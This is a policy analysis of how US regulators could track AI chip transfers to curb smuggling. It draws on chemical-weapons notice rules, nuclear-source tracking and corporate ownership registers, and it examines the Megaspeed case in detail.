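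Under the annex's rules on transfers, a state can send these chemicals only to another member state and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the recipient can't pass them on to a third state. These rules don't let the Secretariat refuse a transfer, but the notice gives it time to compare what the two states have told it and to ask questions.

The Code of Federal Regulations section *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports* requires US companies to notify BIS 45 calendar days before they ship or receive a Schedule 1 chemical, so that the United States can meet the treaty's 30-day deadline. BIS then tells the company the earliest date the shipment can take place. The notice doesn't replace an export license, so an exporter may also need prior approval.

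The treaty's members soon made an exception. Since October 1999, a state transferring 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, for medical or diagnostic use can give notice as late as the time of the transfer. In the United States, the company gives BIS three days' notice of such a transfer instead of 45.

The treaty also requires an annual declaration of the previous year's transfers, within 90 days after that year ends. The advance notices can't replace this declaration because they describe only planned transfers. A chip rule based on advance notice would likewise need a second report after delivery, since a sale can fall through or a buyer can take fewer servers than it ordered.

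### The argument for advance notice

The case for advance notice of chip transfers rests on three claims:

1. Smugglers can divert chips faster than BIS can investigate a sale.
2. BIS would read each notice before the transfer took place.
3. BIS could lawfully stop the transfer.

If all three are true, a report after the sale may come too late, while a notice before it gives BIS a chance to keep the chips from reaching the smugglers.

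The Malaysian shell company's chips sat in a data center for only a few weeks before they went to China, while a serious investigation can take a year or more. Thirty days' notice is also too short for such an investigation, so advance notice helps only if a much shorter check can find something wrong. A short check might have worked in this case, because a brand-new company was placing a very large order. MITI's warning signs include buyers that are shell companies and large deals with newly established companies, and an official could spot both in an afternoon.

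A more patient smuggler could set up the company two years earlier and find it real customers. Advance notice also delays only declared transfers, and the smugglers would have declared only the sale to their Malaysian company. A prompt report of that sale would have given BIS those few weeks to visit the data center, although the racks would still have been full.

Whether BIS would read the notices in time depends on how many arrive and how much checking each one needs. Suppose, for illustration, that it received 1,000 a month and each took an hour to read. Seven people, each working 150 hours a month, could read them all. If 5 percent of the notices called for a site visit, BIS would have to make 50 visits a month, or about eight for each of the six export control officers whom Grunewald and Fist counted in East, South and Southeast Asia, on top of their existing work. At that volume, BIS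 could probably read every notice but would probably not manage to check all the suspicious ones in person.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also asked for more information in NAC notices without giving itself more time to check it. Under the rule in force in December 2025, it asks about the end user's approvals over the past 12 months and any computing cluster that the chips will join. It asked about neither under the November 2024 version, but it has 25 days to check a notice under both.

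If a transfer could go ahead without a reply from BIS, smugglers would benefit from every backlog. Requiring a reply first would turn the notice rule into prior approval, and honest buyers would have to wait whenever BIS fell behind.

BIS's legal power to stop a transfer is clearest when the seller relies on a license exception. BIS can respond to a NAC notice by requiring a license, and eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* bars a company from using an exception after it loses its authorization to do so. A transfer that needs no license is harder to stop because there is no license for BIS to deny. BIS can impose a license requirement on a particular transaction in some circumstances, but a chip rule should explicitly let it pause a transfer for a limited time, though a seller abroad could still ignore the order.

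The argument is therefore convincing for large sales to unfamiliar buyers, where a quick check may expose a shell company, but much weaker for routine transfers between companies that BIS already knows.

### What a 30-day wait costs

New AI chips lose value quickly, so a waiting period can be expensive. Assume that a buyer pays $30 million for servers, that they lose 30 percent of that price over a year at a steady rate, and that they stand idle throughout the notice period when they could have been working. The loss in 30 days is

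$30 million × 0.30 × 30/365 ≈ $0.74 million,

or about 2.5 percent of the price. The same assumptions give these losses for other periods:

| Wait | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| 5 days | $0.12 million |
| 25 days, as for NAC | $0.62 million |
| 30 days, as in Malaysia | $0.74 million |
| 45 days, as for US shipments of Schedule 1 chemicals | $1.11 million |

If the servers instead lose the same percentage of their remaining value each day, they lose more at first, and the 30-day figure rises to about $0.87 million. A buyer that borrowed the full price at 8 percent would also pay about $0.2 million in interest over the 30 days.

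The assumption that the servers stand idle matters most. If a company orders servers three months before delivery, the notice period can run while the manufacturer builds them, so the wait costs nothing. Owners of used servers can keep running them until the handover. But when a server with eight chips needs repair, it may stand idle while its owner waits for one replacement card. A chip rule should exempt repairs from advance notice, much as the chemical weapons treaty exempts small medical shipments of saxitoxin.

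Honest buyers would pay most of this cost, while a smuggler could easily absorb a 2.5 percent loss. On the same assumptions, delaying 100 deliveries of this size by 30 days would cost about $74 million, more than BIS's 2024 enforcement budget of about $55 million. Cutting the wait to five days would save about $62 million of that. It would therefore make sense to hire enough reviewers to meet a short deadline before imposing a long notice period, perhaps using a filing fee to pay them.

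### Different timing for different buyers

BIS doesn't have to use one timing rule for every transfer, and its license rules already depend on the destination and the buyer. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a rule for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that took effect on July 10, 2026. Government agencies, two local AI companies and subsidiaries of certain large US cloud companies can receive advanced chips there without a license, but other buyers still need one. The exporter must check that the company receiving the chips and every end user are on BIS's list of approved entities.

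Companies with an internal compliance program can apply for a permit that covers several shipments, which MITI grants case by case.

A mixed rule for chip transfers could look like this:

| Transfer | Timing |
|---|---|
| Any transfer that already needs a license | Prior approval, then a prompt report of what was delivered |
| First large purchase by an unfamiliar buyer, where no license is needed | Advance notice with a power to object, then a prompt report |
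| Later purchases by the same buyer | One notice for a year's expected purchases, then a prompt report of each delivery |
| Purchase by a buyer that BIS has approved | Prompt report |
| Move between a company's own buildings in one country | Periodic report |
| Repair or replacement | Periodic report |

If a transfer already needs a license, BIS would learn little from a separate advance notice beyond what is in the application, so most of the new information would come from the report after delivery. BIS would learn more from advance notice in countries such as Japan, where a sale to an unfamiliar company may not need a license.

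Smugglers will aim for the lightest category in a mixed rule. They could buy a company that BIS has already approved, so approval should lapse when control of the company changes. The categories also have to be clear enough for a seller to know whether it must wait. For example, the approval for the two UAE companies expires on April 6, 2027, unless they "become US companies" by then, but Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define what that means.

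A smuggler could also buy a few servers honestly to become a familiar customer and then order 300. BIS could prevent this by limiting each notice to a stated quantity, as it does under NAC, and requiring a new notice and waiting period for anything above it.

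## What a report contains and how records are checked

Whether companies report before or after a transfer, BIS can use the report only if it shows which chips are involved, who has them and where they are. The fields below would cover this.

| Field | What the company enters | Why BIS needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | A code for a sale, lease, move, loss, destruction and so on | To know whether to change the owner, holder or address, or close the entry |
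| Chip identifiers | Manufacturer, model and serial number of each chip | To follow one chip through several owners |
| Server identifier | Serial number of the server that contains the chip | To find the chip in a full data center |
| Parties | Account numbers of the owner, old holder and new holder, and the name of the person filing | To match the seller's report with the buyer's, and to know whom to question |
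| Addresses | The buildings that the chip leaves and enters | To know where to send an inspector |
| Dates | Shipping, expected arrival and actual arrival | To notice an overdue delivery |
| Intended use | A code for the company's own AI work, cloud rental, resale and so on | To notice a later change of use that needs a license |
| Supporting documents | Any license number and, for some events, a police report or recycler's certificate | To check the report against evidence from someone else |

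The address should be the building where the chips run, because an inspector would learn little at a registered office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which tracks dangerous radioactive sources, likewise asks for the place where a company uses or stores the source, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the National Source Tracking System*.

BIS should work out a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its model number instead of asking companies to report it. The NRC's system calculates how far each radioactive source has decayed, and some companies that do their own calculation get a different answer because they use a slightly different half-life. If companies calculated TPP themselves, they would probably create similar false discrepancies.

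Intended use is the least reliable field, since a smuggler can enter anything. An inspector can still compare the declared use with what is at the site. For example, a company that declared a cloud business should have customers.

### Tracking chips or servers

A server with eight H200s has its own serial number, and so does each of the eight boards or modules that carry the chips. If BIS tracked only servers, companies would file an eighth as many lines, and an inspector could check 30 servers by walking along the racks.

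But technicians replace failed boards, so after a few years a server may contain few of its original chips. A smuggler could also swap the chips. If the reseller in the invented example replaced the eight H200s in a server in Japan with older cards, the server would still be at the right address with the right number on its case.

The NRC had the same problem with radioactive sources, which hospitals and factories keep inside larger devices. Its tracking rule requires the source's serial number and makes the device's number optional, because users usually remove the source at the end of its life (Federal Register, 2006). According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Development of the National Source Tracking System* (2006), an earlier interim database listed about 3,600 high-risk sources, while NRC staff estimated that there were about 75,000. Staff blamed much of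 the gap on counting some devices as single sources, when one device could contain more than 1,500.

BIS should therefore track each chip and record the server as its current location. It could make an exception for processors that the manufacturer has permanently joined and record them as a single entry. The NRC recommends this for radioactive sources that a manufacturer has sealed in one holder, if the holder has its own serial number.

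Board swaps would need a simple report. Canada's tracking system for radioactive sources has an "exchange" transaction for replacing one source with another in the same device, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2025* (2026). An exchange report for chips would give both serial numbers, the server, and the destination of the old board, which a repair shop may be able to fix and sell.

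Serial numbers on stickers are easy to fake, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed. Data-center GPUs also have identifiers that software can read without anyone opening the server. An inspector should run the software on site, because an owner who ran it could edit the results before sending them.

### How the NRC tracks radioactive sources

The National Source Tracking System is a US precedent for following an item from manufacture to disposal. The NRC launched it in December 2008 to track sealed sources, which are capsules of radioactive material with medical and industrial uses. Terrorists could use the material in a dirty bomb. The system covers only the two most dangerous of five categories, and the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021) puts the number of these sources in the United States at about 80,000. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled AI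 chips alone is almost six times that.

Under eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, license holders must report five events:

| Event | Who reports | Main details, besides the source's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Manufacturer | Initial strength and date of manufacture |
| Transfer | Sender | Recipient, its license number and address, shipping date and expected arrival |
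| Receipt | Recipient | Sender, its license number and the date of receipt |
| Disassembly | Company that takes the source apart | Date |
| Disposal | Company that disposes of the source | Date, method, waste manifest and container number |

Each report is due by the close of the next business day. Congress would have allowed seven days for a change of possession, but the NRC decided this was too long. The system raises an alarm if the sender's and recipient's details don't match. When a company discovers a mistake or a missed report, it has five business days to correct it.

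The NRC also treats disassembly, disposal and destruction as permanent ends to a source's record, but export, loss and theft as reversible, because a source can come back into the country or be found. A chip registry should likewise keep a lost chip on a separate list instead of deleting its record.

Every January, each company compares its own inventory with the NRC's list, including the model and serial number of every source. It files any missing reports and confirms by January 31 that the data is correct. Other NRC rules already make companies physically count their sources at least once a year, so this rule doesn't require a new count. Most chip owners don't have to do a yearly count, so BIS would have to require both the count and the comparison.

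### What auditors found

The NRC's records had many gaps in the system's early years. In December 2009, 106 of 560 transfers, or 19 percent, had gone at least six months without a record of receipt, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* (2010). NRC staff told the auditors that nobody had reported a lost or missing source during the audit. Some gaps came from backlogs, duplicate entries and reports of shipments that had never taken place. If a smuggler had diverted a source, the missing receipt would have been hard to tell apart from these paperwork errors.

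Manual data entry caused most of the trouble. The NRC had designed the system for companies to use online, but its contractor entered about 70 percent of transactions in December 2009, typically from faxes. Some faxes arrived blank or illegible, and the contractor didn't always know whom to call. If the recipient's report went into the system before the sender's, the same shipment could appear twice.

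Companies kept sending faxes partly because online access was hard to get. Each user needed a notarized identity declaration, a smart card and a card reader, and nearly half of the license holders that the auditors surveyed had waited two to six months for access. By May 2010, only 41 percent of license holders had anyone who could log in. The NRC has since offered one-time passwords instead of smart cards. The NRC (2025) also announced a link between the system and its licensing database, because details that companies entered sometimes didn't match their licenses.

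The system was also fairly expensive. By March 2010, the NRC had committed about $20 million to its main contract, including development. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the whole Chip Security Act would cost $12 million, which leaves little room for a registry of this kind.

Newer results from Canada are more encouraging. Canadian inspectors compare the records with the sources on site, and in 2025 they found that license holders had followed the tracking rules in 66 of 72 inspections. Four of the six failures involved reporting periods. In 2022, license holders had followed the rules in 63 of 64 inspections, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *National Sealed Source Registry and Sealed Source Tracking System Report for 2022*. These are counts of inspections, so they don't show how many individual records were wrong.

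### Reconciling the invented lot

Reconciliation means comparing reported transfers with counted stock. For each holder, BIS would calculate:

expected stock = opening stock + receipts − transfers out − destroyed

Suppose the reseller in the invented example had no controlled chips before it received the lot of 800. It has leased out 240 chips and sold 280, and it reports that it destroyed the last 40 in Malaysia. If the lease is still running, the reseller should have

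0 + 800 − (240 + 280) − 40 = 240 chips,

all of them in Japan. The move to Japan doesn't affect the total because the reseller still holds those chips, but BIS should repeat the calculation for each address.

The result depends on what really happened to the last 40 chips:

| What happened to the 40 chips | Reported as destroyed | Expected stock | Counted stock | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
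| Reseller shredded them | 40 | 240 | 240 | None |
| Reseller sold them secretly and reported nothing | 0 | 280 | 240 | 40 missing |
| Reseller sold them secretly and reported them as destroyed | 40 | 240 | 240 | None |
| Reseller hid them in a storeroom and reported them as destroyed | 40 | 240 | 280, if the inspector finds them | 40 too many |

The formula reveals the secret sale only if the reseller doesn't report the chips as destroyed. A false destruction report lowers the expected stock by the number of chips sold, so it matches the actual stock, as it would if the chips had really been destroyed.

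BIS would therefore need separate evidence of destruction. It could require owners to use an approved recycler, which would read the serial numbers before shredding the chips and file its own report. The NRC lets disposal sites rely on the sender's paperwork because opening the containers would expose workers to radiation, but chip recyclers don't face that hazard. A corrupt recycler could still certify chips that it had sold, so BIS should send someone to watch a random sample of large scrappings. It should also keep the serial numbers of destroyed chips on file, so that if one of those chips later turned up in a repair shop or a data center, BIS would know who had reported its destruction.

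Matching totals can also hide a swap. Suppose the reseller replaced the 24 H200s in three of its 30 servers in Japan with older cards. An inspector who counted GPUs would still find 240, but checking serial numbers would reveal the swap. Checking 30 randomly chosen entries from the list of 240 would give the inspector about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

### Chips already in use

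The formula needs an opening stock, and owners already have many chips that no government has counted. The NRC's experience suggests that a first inventory takes years even when every holder has a license. Its licenses stated how much material a company could have, but usually didn't list individual sources. In November 2003, the agency asked roughly 2,600 license holders to report their sources voluntarily, and more than half reported having some in the top two categories.

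This survey produced the interim database that listed 3,600 sources. One staff member told the auditors that the database was probably accurate within a factor of 10, but even 36,000 would have been less than half of the staff estimate. The NRC later planned to copy the data into the new system and have each company correct its own entries. According to a Federal Register (2007) notice, the NRC postponed the deadline for the opening inventory from November 2007 to January 31, 2009, which was more than five years after the first survey.

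BIS could probably move faster by starting with the manufacturers' records. It could ask them for the serial number and first customer of every controlled chip they had sold, ask holders to declare what they have, and compare the two lists. Suppose the manufacturers listed a million chips and holders declared 850,000. The other 150,000 would include chips that owners had scrapped, smuggled or failed to declare. BIS could begin tracing those chips by asking their first customers where they went. EAR record-keeping rules should help with recent sales, but companies may already have thrown away records more than five years old.

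The opening inventory also lets a dishonest holder hide chips. A reseller with 800 chips could declare 700, claim to have sold the rest before reporting began, and then sell those 100 without reporting it. BIS should ask for an invoice or other proof whenever a company declares fewer chips than expected from the manufacturer's records. If the chips have passed through several resellers, BIS may never discover the shortfall.

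BIS could begin with the newest chips and the largest holders, whose records are probably best. Older chips could follow, although some would wear out before their owners had to declare them.

### Who can see the registry

A complete registry would show how much computing power each company has and where. Competitors could use it to infer a company's customers and expansion plans, while a hostile government could use it to choose targets for spying or sabotage. Satellite images and planning documents already reveal many of the largest data centers, so a leak would probably provide more new information about smaller sites and about who uses the chips.

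The NRC treats its tracking data as sensitive but unclassified. A company can see only its own radioactive sources. State regulators can see those of the companies they license, plus lost or stolen sources anywhere in the country. Other agencies get further access only if they need it. During the rulemaking, some commenters worried that the combined data needed more protection than any one company's records, but the NRC added no further measures. In 2010, auditors found that some NRC staff could edit data even though their work didn't require it. One kept this access for two months after a temporary assignment ended. The auditors found no evidence of an internal data breach.

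The June 2026 amendment in the US House would apply the confidentiality provisions of US export control law to the chip record. It would also have the Commerce Department seek public comments on how companies should share information securely, and work out how its rules would apply in countries that restrict the movement of data. But the amendment doesn't specify who could search the record or how the department should protect it.

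Investigators can use the NRC's system to find the last known holder of a radioactive source that turns up somewhere unexpected. A customs officer who finds a crate of GPUs would need the same information quickly, but only for those serial numbers. BIS could let officers look up individual chips but allow only a small team to search by company or address. It could also log every search and require a second person to approve any bulk download. Analysts looking for patterns across companies would have to wait for approval, which would slow some investigations, but a single stolen password could not expose the whole registry.

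BIS could reduce the risk further by collecting less. Contracts and customer lists are among the most sensitive documents and add little to routine matching, so companies could keep them and hand them over on request. BIS should still collect evidence of losses and destruction immediately, because a shell company may have disappeared by the time an investigator asks for the records.

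## The people behind a corporate buyer

Even if every serial number in a registry is correct, officials may not know who has the chips, because they may learn little from a company's name about the people who run it. In the case of the Malaysian shell company, BIS would have needed to know that a Chinese company was behind the purchase.

### Owners, controllers and headquarters

A company's legal owner is whoever appears in its share register. Its beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The two can be different people when a nominee holds shares for someone else, much as a trustee can hold title to an aircraft.

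Control is the power to decide what a company does, and it doesn't require owning shares. Someone can have it through a right to appoint directors, a loan agreement that gives them a veto, or directors who follow their instructions. A company's headquarters is where its senior managers run it, so a company registered in Singapore can have its headquarters in Shenzhen.

### A company with three layers

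Suppose the second Malaysian company in the invented example, which buys 35 servers, belongs to a Singapore company, which belongs to a company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI). An investor called Lin owns part of the BVI company. Lin is on the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of companies and people who generally need a license to receive US-controlled goods. The other shareholders are not on the list.

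A simple 25 percent test multiplies the ownership stakes down the chain and identifies anyone whose resulting share of the buyer is at least 25 percent. BIS's affiliates rule applies a 50 percent test at each link instead. If listed parties own at least half of a company, the rule covers that company and counts its stakes in other companies in full at the next link.

| Lin's stake in the BVI company | BVI company's stake in the Singapore company | Singapore company's stake in the buyer | Lin's share of the buyer | Does the 25% test name Lin? | Does the 50% test cover the buyer? |
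|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% | Yes | No |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 21.6% | No | Yes |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% | No | No |

The lower threshold usually identifies more people, but the third row is an exception. Lin's share of the buyer is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 percent, but she has a majority at every level and can probably choose the buyer's directors, so a control test would identify her. Only that test could identify her in the fourth row, for example if the other 90 percent belonged to relatives who voted as she told them.

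The 50 percent test also works only if Lin is already on a list. If BIS has never heard of her, she can own the whole chain without triggering the affiliates rule, whereas officials would still get her name under a 25 percent test.

### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule | What it asks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate Transparency Act | Which individuals own at least 25 percent of a company or have substantial control? | The Treasury exempted US companies in March 2025 |
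| Affiliates rule | Do listed parties own at least 50 percent of a foreign company? | BIS has suspended it through January 10, 2027 |
| Chip license rules | Does the company or its ultimate parent have its headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country? | In force |

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make it harder to hide behind anonymous companies. The act required most small companies to give the Treasury the names of their beneficial owners, but a 2025 exemption limited that requirement to foreign companies that register to do business in a US state. A front company formed in California can therefore buy controlled servers without reporting its owners under the act.

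The affiliates rule deals with blacklisted companies that buy through subsidiaries. Without it, BIS's restrictions don't automatically apply to a subsidiary with a different name. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that the rule adds up the stakes of different blacklisted parties, so stakes of 30 and 20 percent together meet the 50 percent threshold. The rule covers only foreign companies. It also depends on ownership rather than control, so it would not cover a company that a blacklisted party controls with a 40 percent stake and most of the board seats.

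The rule took effect on September 29, 2025. Six weeks later, on November 10, BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China, then extended the suspension when the two governments extended the truce. BIS has not changed the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), so it will return in January 2027 unless BIS acts again. According to National Law Review, the rule is likely to remain a bargaining tool in trade talks. A chip registry that relied on the rule for ownership checks could lose those checks in the next round of talks.

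The affiliates rule requires sellers to research who owns their customers but doesn't require anyone to report the result. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but can't work out how much, it must determine the size of the stake, get a license or confirm that an exception applies before it ships. BIS may not learn about the ownership unless the seller applies for a license.

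The headquarters test matters most for chips because it already covered Malaysian subsidiaries of Chinese companies when most other Malaysian buyers needed no license. BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in May 2026. National Law Review reports that the November rule requires exporters to document checks on data-center customers, including their direct and indirect ownership and control. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve that before proceeding.

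### Who owned Megaspeed

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Its case shows how little can be learned from a share register. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is compliant and legal, according to Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*. Neither US nor Singaporean authorities had announced charges against it by mid-November 2026.

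Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, owned by 7Road, a Chinese gaming group listed in Hong Kong. The Straits Times' *Alice Huang's other business* traces its later history through corporate records. In March 2023, 7Road sold the company to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, joined the board on March 6, and the company took the name Megaspeed the next day. She left the board eight months later. Ownership of Megaspeed then passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company wholly owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean.

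On paper, Megaspeed had a Singaporean owner. But Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that Alice Huang remained its chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025.

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Yet its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investing activities in 2024. A company can lawfully acquire that much equipment with so little cash, for example through supplier credit or finance from customers, but an official reading those figures would want to know who had paid.

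Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, may be among those behind Megaspeed. The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* reports that in June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged specified computing and network equipment to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations. Culper Research, an investment firm that had bet against Nvidia's stock, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. The records confirm the pledge but not the alleged billions in payments. The Financial Times has reported that Alibaba was a major customer of Megaspeed's cloud service, which could explain the arrangement even if no chips went to China.

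It is also unclear where Megaspeed's managers worked. The Business Times describes a visit to its Singapore office in October 2025 that found no signs of activity, and a tenant in the building said the office had always been empty. An interior design firm seemed to occupy Swiftdata's registered address, and the firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed. Alice Huang was a Hong Kong resident and not based in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. None of this proves that Megaspeed was headquartered in China, but if it or its ultimate parent was, its purchases of controlled chips would have needed licenses.

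### Where the hardware went

Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five countries at the end of 2024, and shipping records show that it sent most of its equipment to those in Malaysia and Indonesia. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025. The companies had bought servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had gone any further.

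The US Commerce Department had opened its own investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and on June 24 BIS officials inspected Megaspeed with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and kept her passport until February 2026. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed any offense over the server declarations, but concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning. The investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue.

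Alice Huang also owned a Hong Kong company, VFO, that traded with Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The Straits Times found 100 trade entries for VFO's sales to the Indonesian and Malaysian subsidiaries, and 13 for its equipment purchases from the Indonesian one. VFO supplied Nvidia-branded networking equipment and other components, so the entries don't show that it handled controlled chips. Huang transferred her VFO shares to another BVI company in April 2025 and resigned as a director on June 23, the day before the inspection. The new owner shares an address with Huang Le Limited, but many BVI companies share an agent's address. Nobody has established who is behind the new owner.

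In the most direct allegation of diversion, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, according to Ng in *Five takeaways from Jensen Huang's 11-hour questioning in Washington*. Even if the report is correct, investigators would need the chips' serial numbers to show that they had once belonged to Megaspeed.

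On November 23, 2026, the US government moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that the listing includes six affiliates. The listing wouldn't automatically cover a new subsidiary while the affiliates rule is suspended, but the subsidiary would still need a license in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

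### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its records. The company points out that it did so voluntarily. Gioino reports that BIS had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that a seller needs a license for a particular customer.

The ban may not have covered the whole group. According to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), Chris McGuire, an export control specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, said that Megaspeed kept buying chips after the ban. He asked whether Nvidia had also stopped selling to Speedmatrix and the Indonesian subsidiary. Shipping records show that an Nvidia baseboard for high-performance GPUs reached Speedmatrix on November 18, 2025, five months after the ban. But the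 records list it as a shipment from Megaspeed, which might have bought it before June.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is not related to Alice Huang but has acknowledged a relationship with her. He resigned on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On December 1, leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for almost 12 hours. He said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

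Lawmakers also asked about Nvidia's checks. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, Huang couldn't recall whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or on Alice Huang, or why Nvidia had stopped supplying it (Ozimek, 2026, *Key takeaways from Huang’s congressional testimony*). He said he had relied on Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, for customer checks. He also said he hadn't known early on that Megaspeed was on the no-sell list. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, did not find this credible.

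Accounts differ on whether Huang admitted that Nvidia's own chips had reached China. Representative Gregory Meeks said in a written statement that he had. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Meeks said Huang had acknowledged the diversion of American AI chips without specifically saying they were Nvidia's. In neither account does Huang admit anything about Megaspeed. The committees had not yet released a transcript.

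Nvidia's chief executive may not know the details of one customer, even a very large one, so his answers are weak evidence of what the company's compliance staff knew. Their files would be better evidence, though any gaps in them might not amount to legal knowledge of a diversion. If the staff checked Megaspeed's share register in 2024, they would have found a Singaporean owner and no obvious reason to refuse the sale.

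### Which report would have helped, and when

No one has proved that Megaspeed diverted chips, so the table shows what BIS could have learned from each report if the company had filed it honestly.

| Report | When it would have been due | What BIS would have learned | What it would not have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of 25 percent or more | When Swiftdata became the owner | Tan's name | That Alice Huang still ran the company |
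| People with control | November 2023, when she left the board | Alice Huang's name and where she worked | Where the chips were |
| Companies with a claim on the chips | June 2024 | Alibaba's link through Apex | Whether Alibaba ever had the chips |
| Transfers within the group | From 2024, with each delivery | Which buildings in Malaysia and Indonesia to inspect | Any later move that the holder hid |
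| Yearly inventory | January 2025 | The serial number and address of each chip | Missing chips, unless someone checked on site |

The report on control would have been the most useful early warning. BIS would have received it before most of Megaspeed's growth in 2024, and about 19 months before BIS officials met Alice Huang at the inspection. It would have given BIS reason to ask whether Megaspeed's headquarters was really in Singapore, and therefore whether its purchases needed a license. Neither percentage test would have raised that question, because Tan owned all of Swiftdata and no published record shows a blacklisted party with a stake in it.

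Ownership reports could raise suspicion, but to expose a diversion, BIS would have had to compare an inventory with the chips in the racks. Under a yearly count like the one for radioactive sources, Megaspeed would have declared its 2024 purchases in January 2025, and inspectors could have started looking for the chips five months before they visited. If the chips were all in place, the same check could have cleared the company. Instead, Megaspeed didn't announce until November 2026 that a US law firm would lead a census of its GPUs.

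Transfer reports would also have given the two governments information to exchange. Singapore's police asked the United States and other countries for information. If BIS had had a list of serial numbers and delivery addresses from those reports, it could have told the police which Malaysian data centers to ask about.

### Nominees, unchecked registers and privacy

Smugglers may use nominees and lie in ownership reports. Alice Huang's inaccurate answers to the police suggest that a form alone might not have revealed her role. BIS should therefore ask for facts that are harder to invent, such as who can sign for the company's bank account, who negotiated the purchase and who financed the chips, since a nominee with a modest income would have trouble explaining a $100 million order.

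An honest answer about ownership may not be enough. In a separate case in Singapore, which involves about $140 million according to Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025), prosecutors allege that a man named Li Ming bought servers from Supermicro by falsely naming a company he controlled as their end user. Li could have truthfully declared that he controlled the company and still lied about who would use the servers. But that declaration would have linked the buyer to the named end user and shown Supermicro that it needed independent evidence.

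Governments also tend to collect ownership data without checking it. In 2016 the United Kingdom opened a public register of people with significant control over companies, and for years it accepted most entries without verifying them. Singapore has a register of controllers, with a 25 percent threshold for shares, but the public can't see what Megaspeed filed there.

BIS would have far fewer companies to check than a national register does. If 500 new corporate buyers opened accounts each year and each took an analyst two days to check, the work would take 1,000 working days, or roughly five full-time staff. BIS could save time by accepting the public filings of companies listed on major stock exchanges. It could then concentrate on private companies that had recently changed owners or grown very quickly, both of which Megaspeed did within about a year.

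Privacy is a better objection, because most of the people in the register would be lawful investors. Some have good reasons to keep a stake private, such as fear of kidnapping or of revealing a business plan to competitors. The European Union's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers in 2022 because it interfered too much with privacy. A chip rule could require the names of only those people who control a buyer or own at least 25 percent of it, and BIS could keep the names confidential.

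If BIS kept the whole register secret, though, nobody outside the government could notice that a resigned director was still running a company. Journalists and researchers pieced together much of Megaspeed's ownership from public company records when BIS had not yet blacklisted the company. BIS could reasonably compromise by publishing the chain of companies behind each large buyer and sharing the individuals' names only with the sellers that need to check them.

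## Aircraft registration as a precedent

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which registers civil aircraft in the United States, has long dealt with hidden owners. Aircraft are expensive and easy to move abroad, and people often own them through shell companies or trusts. Private owners also sell them to each other without a licensed dealer. The registry held 294,221 aircraft in 2018, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020).

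### How an aircraft changes hands

Suppose Reed sells a small plane to Jones, and both are US citizens.

1. Reed signs a bill of sale and gives it to Jones.
2. Jones sends the FAA the bill of sale, a $5 fee and an application in which she certifies that she is a US citizen. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR § 47.3), she can fly with a temporary authorization on board until her certificate arrives.
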